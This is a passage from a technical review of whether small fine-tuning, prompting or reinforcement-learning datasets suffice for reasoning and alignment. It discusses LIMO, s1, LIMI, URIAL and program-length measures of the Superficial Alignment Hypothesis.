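A model that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time solves the whole problem 60% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Sun and colleagues tested this compounding by breaking one AIME geometry problem into four parts. LIMO's success rates on the parts were 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 25%. The product of these rates is 19%, and LIMO solved the whole problem in one of eight attempts. QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model trained with extensive reinforcement learning, had a success rate of 87.5% on the last part and solved the whole problem in six of eight attempts. Going by this example, a small dataset can teach a model which steps to take without making it reliable on the difficult ones.

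On the four extremely hard problems, accuracy stayed at or near zero regardless of the number of training examples. The public models trained only on worked solutions also scored at or near zero, and DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 9%. One of the problems is to find the probability that a randomly colored octagon can be rotated so that its blue corners land where red ones had been. The simplest method is to count cases by the number of blue corners, but R1 kept returning to a standard formula that makes the problem harder. A model trained on R1's solutions is unlikely to learn a method that R1 doesn't use.

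### Ordinary solutions from a good teacher

LIMO and s1 both credit careful selection for their success. Sun and colleagues tested this by choosing about a thousand problems that closely resembled the medium and hard AIME questions. The model trained on them scored 56.0%, against 55.7% for the general set of a thousand in the table above. This 0.3-point gap is smaller than the variation among the four training runs on each set. A set chosen to be *unlike* the AIME questions scored 49.6%, so the subject matter had some effect.

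This result is weaker evidence against LIMO than it seems, because Sun and colleagues selected examples for similarity to the test, whereas Ye and colleagues selected for difficulty and well-made solutions. Sun and colleagues' general set was not entirely random either, since they spread it evenly over seven branches of mathematics and used long solutions. But that took very little effort, and the resulting model did as well as LIMO (53.8%) and s1.1 (56.3%) in the same tests.

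Ye and colleagues' own experiments suggest something similar. They trained one model on 500 randomly chosen past AIME problems with solutions from R1, and it scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, within 6 points of LIMO. A model trained on 500 easy problems scored about 16 points lower. In another experiment, they sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five grades of quality. Training on the best grade rather than the worst raised scores by about 15 points on AIME and 12 on MATH500. The worst solutions mostly listed steps with little explanation and rarely checked anything, so the experiment also compares long, self-checking reasoning with short answers.

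The choice of teacher model had the largest effect. The s1 and s1.1 datasets contain the same thousand questions, but Gemini wrote the solutions for s1 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote those for s1.1. In Sun and colleagues' tests, switching from Gemini's solutions to DeepSeek-R1's raised AIME scores by 20 points, while going from 1,000 to 20,000 examples raised them by 8.

Muennighoff and colleagues did find a benefit from selection. Training on a random thousand examples from their pool gave a score of 36.7% on AIME, 13 points below the selected thousand, and training on a thousand chosen only for variety gave 26.7%. These scores are again based on single answers to 30 problems. On MATH500, the selected set led the random one by only 2.4 points. Their pool also contained many questions that the model could already solve, so many examples in a random draw are wasted. Sun and colleagues drew from long,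 correct solutions, so choosing at random sacrifices less.

Huang and Guo relaxed the standards further, taking 1,000 maths examples from an OpenThoughts collection and checking only that each had a boxed final answer. Trained on these without any invented characters, the assistant averaged 68.8% over two years of AIME, MATH500 and GPQA, compared with 61.6% when trained on LIMO's data. The largest gap was on GPQA. In this test, a thousand barely filtered examples from a good teacher did at least as well as LIMO's carefully filtered ones.

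The same study found that 15,000 examples from the same source did about 15% worse than 1,000, but the training schedule, rather than the size of the dataset, may explain the gap. Huang and Guo say that all their models received 240 updates of 48 examples each, or 11,520 examples. A model with 1,000 examples would see each of them more than 11 times. If the 15,000-example run used the same schedule, it ended before the model had seen all its data once. Its worse performance would then be expected from the results of *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling*, which favored repeating a small set of long reasoning examples.

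### Getting back to the question

Most benchmarks test a model only on its own uninterrupted reasoning. Li and Goyal tested what happens when something misleading interrupts it. They took questions that each of their 15 models solved in all eight attempts, and cut off each model's reasoning partway through. They then inserted the beginning of the same model's reasoning about a different question and let it continue. A model recovers if it identifies the inserted text as irrelevant and still answers the original question.

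On maths, the 15 models recovered 74.9% of the time on average. LIMO had the lowest rate, at 29.3%. Qwen3-1.7B, which has about a twentieth as many parameters as LIMO and scored lower on the ordinary maths tests, recovered 98.4% of the time. When Li and Goyal kept the opening paragraph of the original reasoning, where models usually restate the question, LIMO's recovery rate improved but stayed below 60%.

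Training on only 817 examples may not explain the poor result, since the next-worst model, AM-Thinking-32B, recovered 33.4% of the time and had trained on 2.84 million examples followed by reinforcement learning. Li and Goyal therefore ran a controlled experiment, training a 3-billion-parameter model on LIMO's data, on another small set of difficult problems, and on two larger sets of more than 8,000 examples. The small sets did not always make recovery worse, but versions saved at different points in training had very different recovery rates despite similar benchmark scores. With the larger sets, the rates were steady. A developer who trains on a small set and picks a version by its benchmark score therefore risks choosing one that recovers poorly.

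The choice of teacher also affected recovery. Models that learned from AM-Thinking's solutions recovered less often than those that learned from other teachers, even though Li and Goyal used only its correct solutions. Reinforcement learning on about 8,000 maths problems then raised recovery by 15 to 29 points. Li and Goyal suggest that reinforcement learning constantly makes a model deal with its own mistakes, which it never has to do when learning from correct solutions.

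### Few problems for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on maths requires problems with known answers, but it doesn't require worked solutions. The model writes several attempts at each problem, a program marks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *LIMR* (2025) extends the "less is more" claim to this setting, reporting that training on 1,389 problems selected from a set of 8,523 worked at least as well as training on the full set.

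This claim is about which problems to select, and its count of problems is not comparable to LIMO's count of examples. The model writes new solutions each time it returns to a problem, so it can learn from many thousands of solutions, including wrong ones, to the same 1,389 problems. Using fewer problems therefore reduces the work of collecting them but may not reduce computing much. The result is also weak evidence about whether a thousand fixed demonstrations are enough.

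### Seventy-eight examples for an agent

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line and reacting to the results. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GLM-4.5, a model with 355 billion parameters, on 78 examples of such work. Its score on the AgencyBench benchmark rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. The same model scored 47.8% when trained instead on a public dataset of 10,000 coding-agent examples.

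The 78 examples are long. Each is a complete record of a doctoral student working with GPT-5 until a software or research task was done. They average 42,400 tokens, so the set has about 3.3 million, more than four times as much text as LIMA's thousand examples. GLM-4.5 could also already do agent work, since its developers had built it for that.

AgencyBench has ten multi-part tasks, such as building a chat program or answering questions about basketball players' careers. All 15 people credited with the benchmark are also among LIMI's authors. The group used its own command-line program to record the training examples and run the tests.

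The training and test material may also overlap. Xiao and colleagues give a five-part project to build the board game Gomoku as an example of a request that makes a good demonstration. The same project is the third task in AgencyBench, and they do not make clear whether it was also in the training set. Many of the research requests in the training set came from the group's own papers, including one on how well language models follow people's changing mental states. One AgencyBench task is to compare models on the dataset from that paper. A gain on ten tasks from the same people is therefore weak evidence of a general improvement, although none of this proves that the model trained on the test.

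Xiao and colleagues also tested LIMI on seven measures from other groups' benchmarks, which cover customer-service tools, coding, data science and scientific computing. Their published average of 57.2% includes AgencyBench. The table averages only the published scores on the seven measures.

| Training of GLM-4.5 | Examples | AgencyBench | Seven outside measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.1% | 42.1% |
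| LIMI | 78 | 73.5% | 45.6% |
| CC-Bench records | 260 | 29.2% | 43.5% |
| Coding-agent set | 10,000 | 47.8% | 38.0% |
| Web-agent set | 7,610 | 36.7% | 32.4% |

On the outside tests, LIMI still comes first, but its lead over the untrained model shrinks from 28 points to 3.5. More than a third of that remaining lead comes from a single test of retail customer service. The two large datasets made the model worse on these tests, which accounts for part of LIMI's lead over them. Their records come from different tools and cover different kinds of task, so the comparison can't show how 10,000 examples made in LIMI's way would have done.

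The outside tests also count against the claim that the group's command-line program brings out the model's abilities. Xiao and colleagues report that LIMI averages 57.2% with the program and 50.0% without it, but only the first average includes AgencyBench. On the seven outside measures alone, LIMI scored 45.6% with the program and 50.0% without it. The untrained model scored 48.7% without the program, 1.3 points below LIMI.

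### What the starting model contributed

The most direct evidence that small reasoning datasets depend on earlier training comes from Ye and colleagues, who trained an older Alibaba assistant, Qwen1.5-32B, on the same 817 LIMO examples as Qwen2.5-32B. The two have the same architecture and number of parameters, but the older model's pretraining included less mathematics and code, and of lower quality. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH500, against 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer model. The models differ in other ways too, so mathematics in pretraining may not explain the whole gap, but the LIMO examples evidently could not make up for whatever the older model lacked.

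That doesn't mean Qwen2.5 could already solve the problems reliably. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the untrained assistant solved a third of the AIME problems at least once in eight attempts, while LIMO solved about 88%, close to DeepSeek-R1's 90%. Muennighoff and colleagues took the untrained assistant's most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem, and it still scored below s1. If the examples drew out an existing ability, the assistant almost never showed it when left to write its usual short solutions.

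Researchers still disagree about whether fine-tuning expands what a model can solve or only teaches it a format. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) report both views in their survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. One study they cite improved a model's reasoning with only ten examples whose content was corrupted, which suggests that the model had copied a format. Others found that fine-tuning enlarges the set of problems a model can solve when it has many attempts. Yu and colleagues conclude that the structure and quality of the reasoning matter more than the number of examples.

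The tests since 2025 support much of that conclusion, particularly on structure, since long solutions from a good teacher worked well even without careful selection. But the survey relies on LIMO and s1 for its claim that fewer than a thousand examples are often enough. Yu and colleagues also warn that many findings in this area are correlations. For instance, longer reasoning usually comes with harder problems and a different teacher.

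On Sun and colleagues' AIME tests, training on about 1,000 examples with R1's reasoning raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 15% to about 55%, and training on 100,000 to 1 million raised it to between 64% and 72%. On Li and Goyal's larger collection of questions, LIMO scored 5 points lower than the model trained on 800,000 examples. For a model that already knows the mathematics, a small dataset can produce most of the improvement, but it has not matched the large ones. Much of the remaining difference is in how reliably the model completes a long solution, which matters a good deal to users who ask only once.

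## Can alignment be superficial if small datasets fall short?

Small datasets have fallen short of large ones on maths, precise instructions and long reasoning problems. Some researchers treat this as evidence against the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the claim that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's abilities and alignment selects a format. Others treat the successes of small datasets as evidence for the hypothesis. Both inferences are weak, because the number of examples needed to bring out an ability doesn't by itself show where the ability came from.

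### Two arguments and their weak premises

Zhou and colleagues call the sufficiency of a small dataset a "corollary" of the hypothesis. If they are right, a shortfall counts against the hypothesis:

1. If a model acquired an ability in pretraining, a few examples are enough to make it use that ability as well as it ever will.
2. A few examples are not enough for grade-school maths, where accuracy keeps rising over thousands of examples.
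3. Therefore the model did not acquire all of its mathematical ability in pretraining.

Raghavendra and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion. The evidence for premise 2 is good, but premise 1 is false, because a model can hold information without using it in its answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether open models could tell true statements from false ones, including statements containing "not". A simple classifier using the models' internal states was right almost every time, even before post-training. Several pretrained models still answered badly, and post-training fixed their answers.

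A rising accuracy curve can't show whether a model already had an ability before training. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can start from the same score and both improve with more data.

The shortfall does count against the other half of the hypothesis, that alignment teaches only a format. On GSM8K, reasoning errors went on falling after formatting errors had levelled off, so the later examples taught something else. (A defender could call careful reasoning a format too, but then the word covers almost anything.)

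The argument in the other direction starts from a success:

1. A small dataset turned a pretrained model into a good assistant.
2. A small dataset can teach only a format.
3. Therefore the model learned only a format, and its abilities came from pretraining.

Zhou and colleagues reason this way when they write that LIMA's results "strongly" support the hypothesis. Premise 2 fails in an experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues. They took a version of Llama-3 8B already trained on the answer format with older facts, then trained it on 100 news events from after its pretraining data ended. Its accuracy on direct questions about the events rose from 32% to 81%. The model could have simply memorized those answers, because the questions were in the training data. But its accuracy also rose from 27% to 55% on questions that required a further step and were not in the training data, so the hundred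 examples had taught it new facts.

Small datasets can also change a model's judgments. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts, some written by people and some by AI, to a fine-tuning dataset. The model became better at telling human from AI writing in newspapers and textbooks, but its judgments of chat messages reversed, so it tended to label human messages as AI and AI messages as human. The classifiers that use the model's representation of the texts hardly changed. This fits the idea that the underlying information comes from pretraining, but fine-tuning changed the model's judgments as well as the format of its answers.

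How much a model can learn from an example depends on what it has already learned. Suppose earlier training has narrowed a task down to 1,024 equally likely rules. An example that fits only one of them provides 10 bits of information, which is enough to identify the rule. Donoway and colleagues make the same point with toy models.

### Alignment by prompt

Prompting gives cleaner evidence about pretraining than fine-tuning does, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduces URIAL, a 1,011-token prompt containing general instructions and three example exchanges. The example answers greet the user, and two of them end with a friendly summary or caution. When a user's question follows this prompt, a pretrained model answers in the same style.

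They first compared pretrained and aligned models token by token. The aligned model wrote a response, and they checked how highly the pretrained model ranked the chosen token at each position. The pretrained model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The remaining 7.8% were mostly words such as "However" and "Thank", or parts of refusals and warnings.

This result supports the hypothesis less strongly than the percentages suggest. At every position, the pretrained model was given the good response up to that point, so the test measured whether it could continue a good response, which is easier than producing one. A few tokens can also determine whether a response is right. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and leaving out a single subtraction makes the baker's sum wrong.

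Lin and colleagues then had GPT-4 and ChatGPT score responses from 1 to 5 for qualities such as clarity, factuality and safety. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, against 4.44 for its developer's fine-tuned version. Llama-2 70B also did better with URIAL (4.74 against 4.67), but Llama-2 7B did worse (4.33 against 4.47). URIAL's examples have the style that model judges tend to reward, so these scores may overstate its quality. Lin and colleagues accept that coding, maths and agent tasks may still need fine-tuning.

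*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on more models using MT-Bench, including its follow-up questions.

| Pretrained model | URIAL, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Official assistant, first turn | Official assistant, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B (v0.1) | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
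| Llama-3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL won the first turn only with Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. It lost on the average of both turns with every model tested. Much of the second-turn gap may come from the prompt's examples, which had only one turn. When Zhao and colleagues added a second turn to the examples, Llama-3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below its official assistant's 7.73.

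URIAL's examples account for only part of its success. Lin and colleagues had the models always pick the most likely next token, with a penalty for repetition. Under those settings, a later version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

Adding good examples to the prompt stopped helping after about 10 to 30 examples, while fine-tuning on the same data kept improving results up to 4,000 examples. With Llama-3.1 8B, however, fine-tuning took at least 2,000 examples to match the best first-turn score from prompting. The number of examples required therefore depends on whether they are used in a prompt or for fine-tuning, which is another reason not to infer where an ability came from based on the size of a dataset.

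The content of the examples mattered as well as their style. Zhao and colleagues took a prompt with six examples and moved each answer to the next question, so the wording stayed the same but the answers no longer matched the questions. Llama-3.1 8B's first-turn score fell from 7.81 to 2.13 on a scale that starts at 1.

### Measuring superficiality in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace the count of examples with a different quantity, the length of a computer program. They define a task $T$ by a distribution $p$ of inputs and a function $S$ that scores each output. For grade-school maths, $S$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A program's score is its average over the inputs:

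$$\mathrm{score}_T(P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[S(x,P(x))\big]$$

The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target. Without a language model, such a program would have to contain everything needed to understand a word problem and solve it. The second definition lets the program use a model with parameters $\theta$ free of charge:

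$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

The difference between the two complexities, $C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$, is the information the model contains about the task. On this account, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is the claim that many useful tasks are very complex without a pretrained model but simple with one.

Suppose, with invented figures, that only four programs can use a certain model to solve problems like the baker's:

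| What the program does | Length in bits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the question to the model | 3,000 | 20% |
| Puts two solved problems in front of the question | 5,000 | 60% |
| Trains the model on 500 stored problems, then asks | 100,000 | 72% |
| Loads a million retrained parameters, then asks | 16,000,000 | 76% |

The complexity is 5,000 bits for a target of 50%, 100,000 bits for 70% and 16 million bits for 75%. If the shortest program that reaches 70% without the model is a billion bits long, the model contains 999.9 million bits of information about the task at that level.

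The table also shows how the definition connects three kinds of evidence that had seemed unrelated. LIMA and LIMO trained on few examples, other researchers changed few parameters, and URIAL changed only the prompt. Each is a way of writing a short program, so all three can be compared on one scale.

### What a few hundred bytes can do

No procedure can compute the minimum program length in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote many programs and kept the shortest for each score. These lengths are upper limits, since someone may find a shorter program. Each length includes the Python script and any stored data or parameters, but not standard software libraries.

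The pretrained model compresses the stored examples. A token to which it assigns probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1000 takes about 10. Examples to which the model assigns high probability therefore take few bits to store.

The experiments tested three pretrained models, SmolLM3 3B and two sizes of Olmo3, on GSM8K, IFEval and English-to-French translation. Before adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3 32B's GSM8K score to 72.2%. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3 7B's translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The best programs at these lengths were mostly prompts. The script for a prompt takes 3,704 bits alone, so the prompts may have added only a few hundred bits.

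Pretraining made this possible. With the same methods, the pretrained Olmo3 7B scored at best 67.6% on GSM8K, while a copy with random parameters scored at best 1.1%. This is strong evidence for one half of the hypothesis, that a model's abilities come from pretraining.

Higher scores required much longer programs. Olmo3 32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times the length needed to score 6 points lower. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this to answer Raghavendra and colleagues, arguing that a task can be simple at 72% and complex at 78%, so continued improvement with more data is compatible with the hypothesis. The reply works, but they set no limit on how long a program may be, or how low a target score may be, before adaptation stops being superficial, so it is hard to say what result would refute their version.

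Some of the upper limits are loose. SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of 50 billion bits, or about 6 gigabytes, which is the size of the whole model. The program therefore probably stores a complete retrained copy. A program that stored the training data and repeated the training should be over a thousand times shorter, since the researchers estimate that the data takes about 30 million bits.

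The experiments also could not measure how complex the tasks are without a model, so how much information a model contains remains unknown. Each program solves one narrow task, whereas an assistant has to handle thousands and recognize which one the user wants. The score is an average over ordinary inputs, so failing on rare requests or on prompts written to get around a refusal barely lowers it. One could define a task made up of such prompts, but the experiments did not include one.

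### A short program may need many examples

A program's length doesn't measure how much work it took to find. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes) and raised the GSM8K accuracy of the assistant version of Qwen2.5 7B from 76% to 91%. Measured by program length, this change is extremely superficial. But finding the 13 numbers took about 90,000 attempts in reinforcement learning, with four attempts per problem in each of three passes over about 7,500 problems. Training the same 13 numbers with SFT instead raised accuracy to only 83%.

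Some of the 15-point gain may come from formatting. The same study cites an earlier GSM8K score of 88.2% for the untrained model, from a different set-up, and that score would leave little room for improvement. The improvement on harder problems is more convincing. In a separate run with harder training problems, an update of the same size raised the average over six maths tests from 40.3% to 50.1%.

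### Form from eight false sums

Reinforcement learning also changes how much a model must learn from the demonstrations. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, collected wrong solutions from a model, sorted the mistakes into six types, such as using the wrong operation or skipping a step, and inserted these mistakes into correct worked solutions from GSM8K. A program carried each error through to the final answer. They kept one correct dataset and made 360 corrupted ones by varying the type and place of the error, the share of corrupted solutions, and whether the reasoning, the answer or both were wrong.

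They trained OLMo-2 1B, a small pretrained model, on each dataset, then used reinforcement learning on the original problems. A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right. After SFT alone, accuracy was 43.6% with correct solutions and 13.8% when every solution was spoiled. After reinforcement learning, it was about 60% in both cases.

Misra and colleagues then cut the demonstrations down to simple sums laid out like GSM8K solutions. In the false version, an example might give the sum of 655 and 115 as 26.

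| Demonstrations before reinforcement learning | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 60.7% |
| Eight correct sums | 60.9% |
| Eight false sums | 69.3% |

The model can't have learned arithmetic from eight incorrect sums. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT taught it the form of a solution and reinforcement learning taught it the reasoning. The grading method supports the claim about form, because the program accepted an answer only if it followed a particular marker, and the model trained without demonstrations formatted its solutions badly. That model solved 80.1% of the problems at least once when given 32 attempts, so many of its failures with two attempts may have come from not presenting the answer properly.

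It is harder to interpret why starting from false sums worked better than starting from correct GSM8K solutions. Surprisingly, false sums also beat correct ones by 8 points at this size, so chance differences between training runs may be large. But models that started from 16 or more sums, true or false, always finished ahead of every version that started from GSM8K solutions. Misra and colleagues suggest that long training on one style of solution leaves reinforcement learning less room to explore.

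The experiment used only eight demonstrations, but the reinforcement learning used all 7,473 training problems with their correct answers, so the result does not show that eight examples are enough to teach maths. It also doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning created the reasoning or made an existing ability more reliable. All the results come from one dataset and a model with a billion parameters. A larger model might need even less help with form, or might lose more by starting from false sums.
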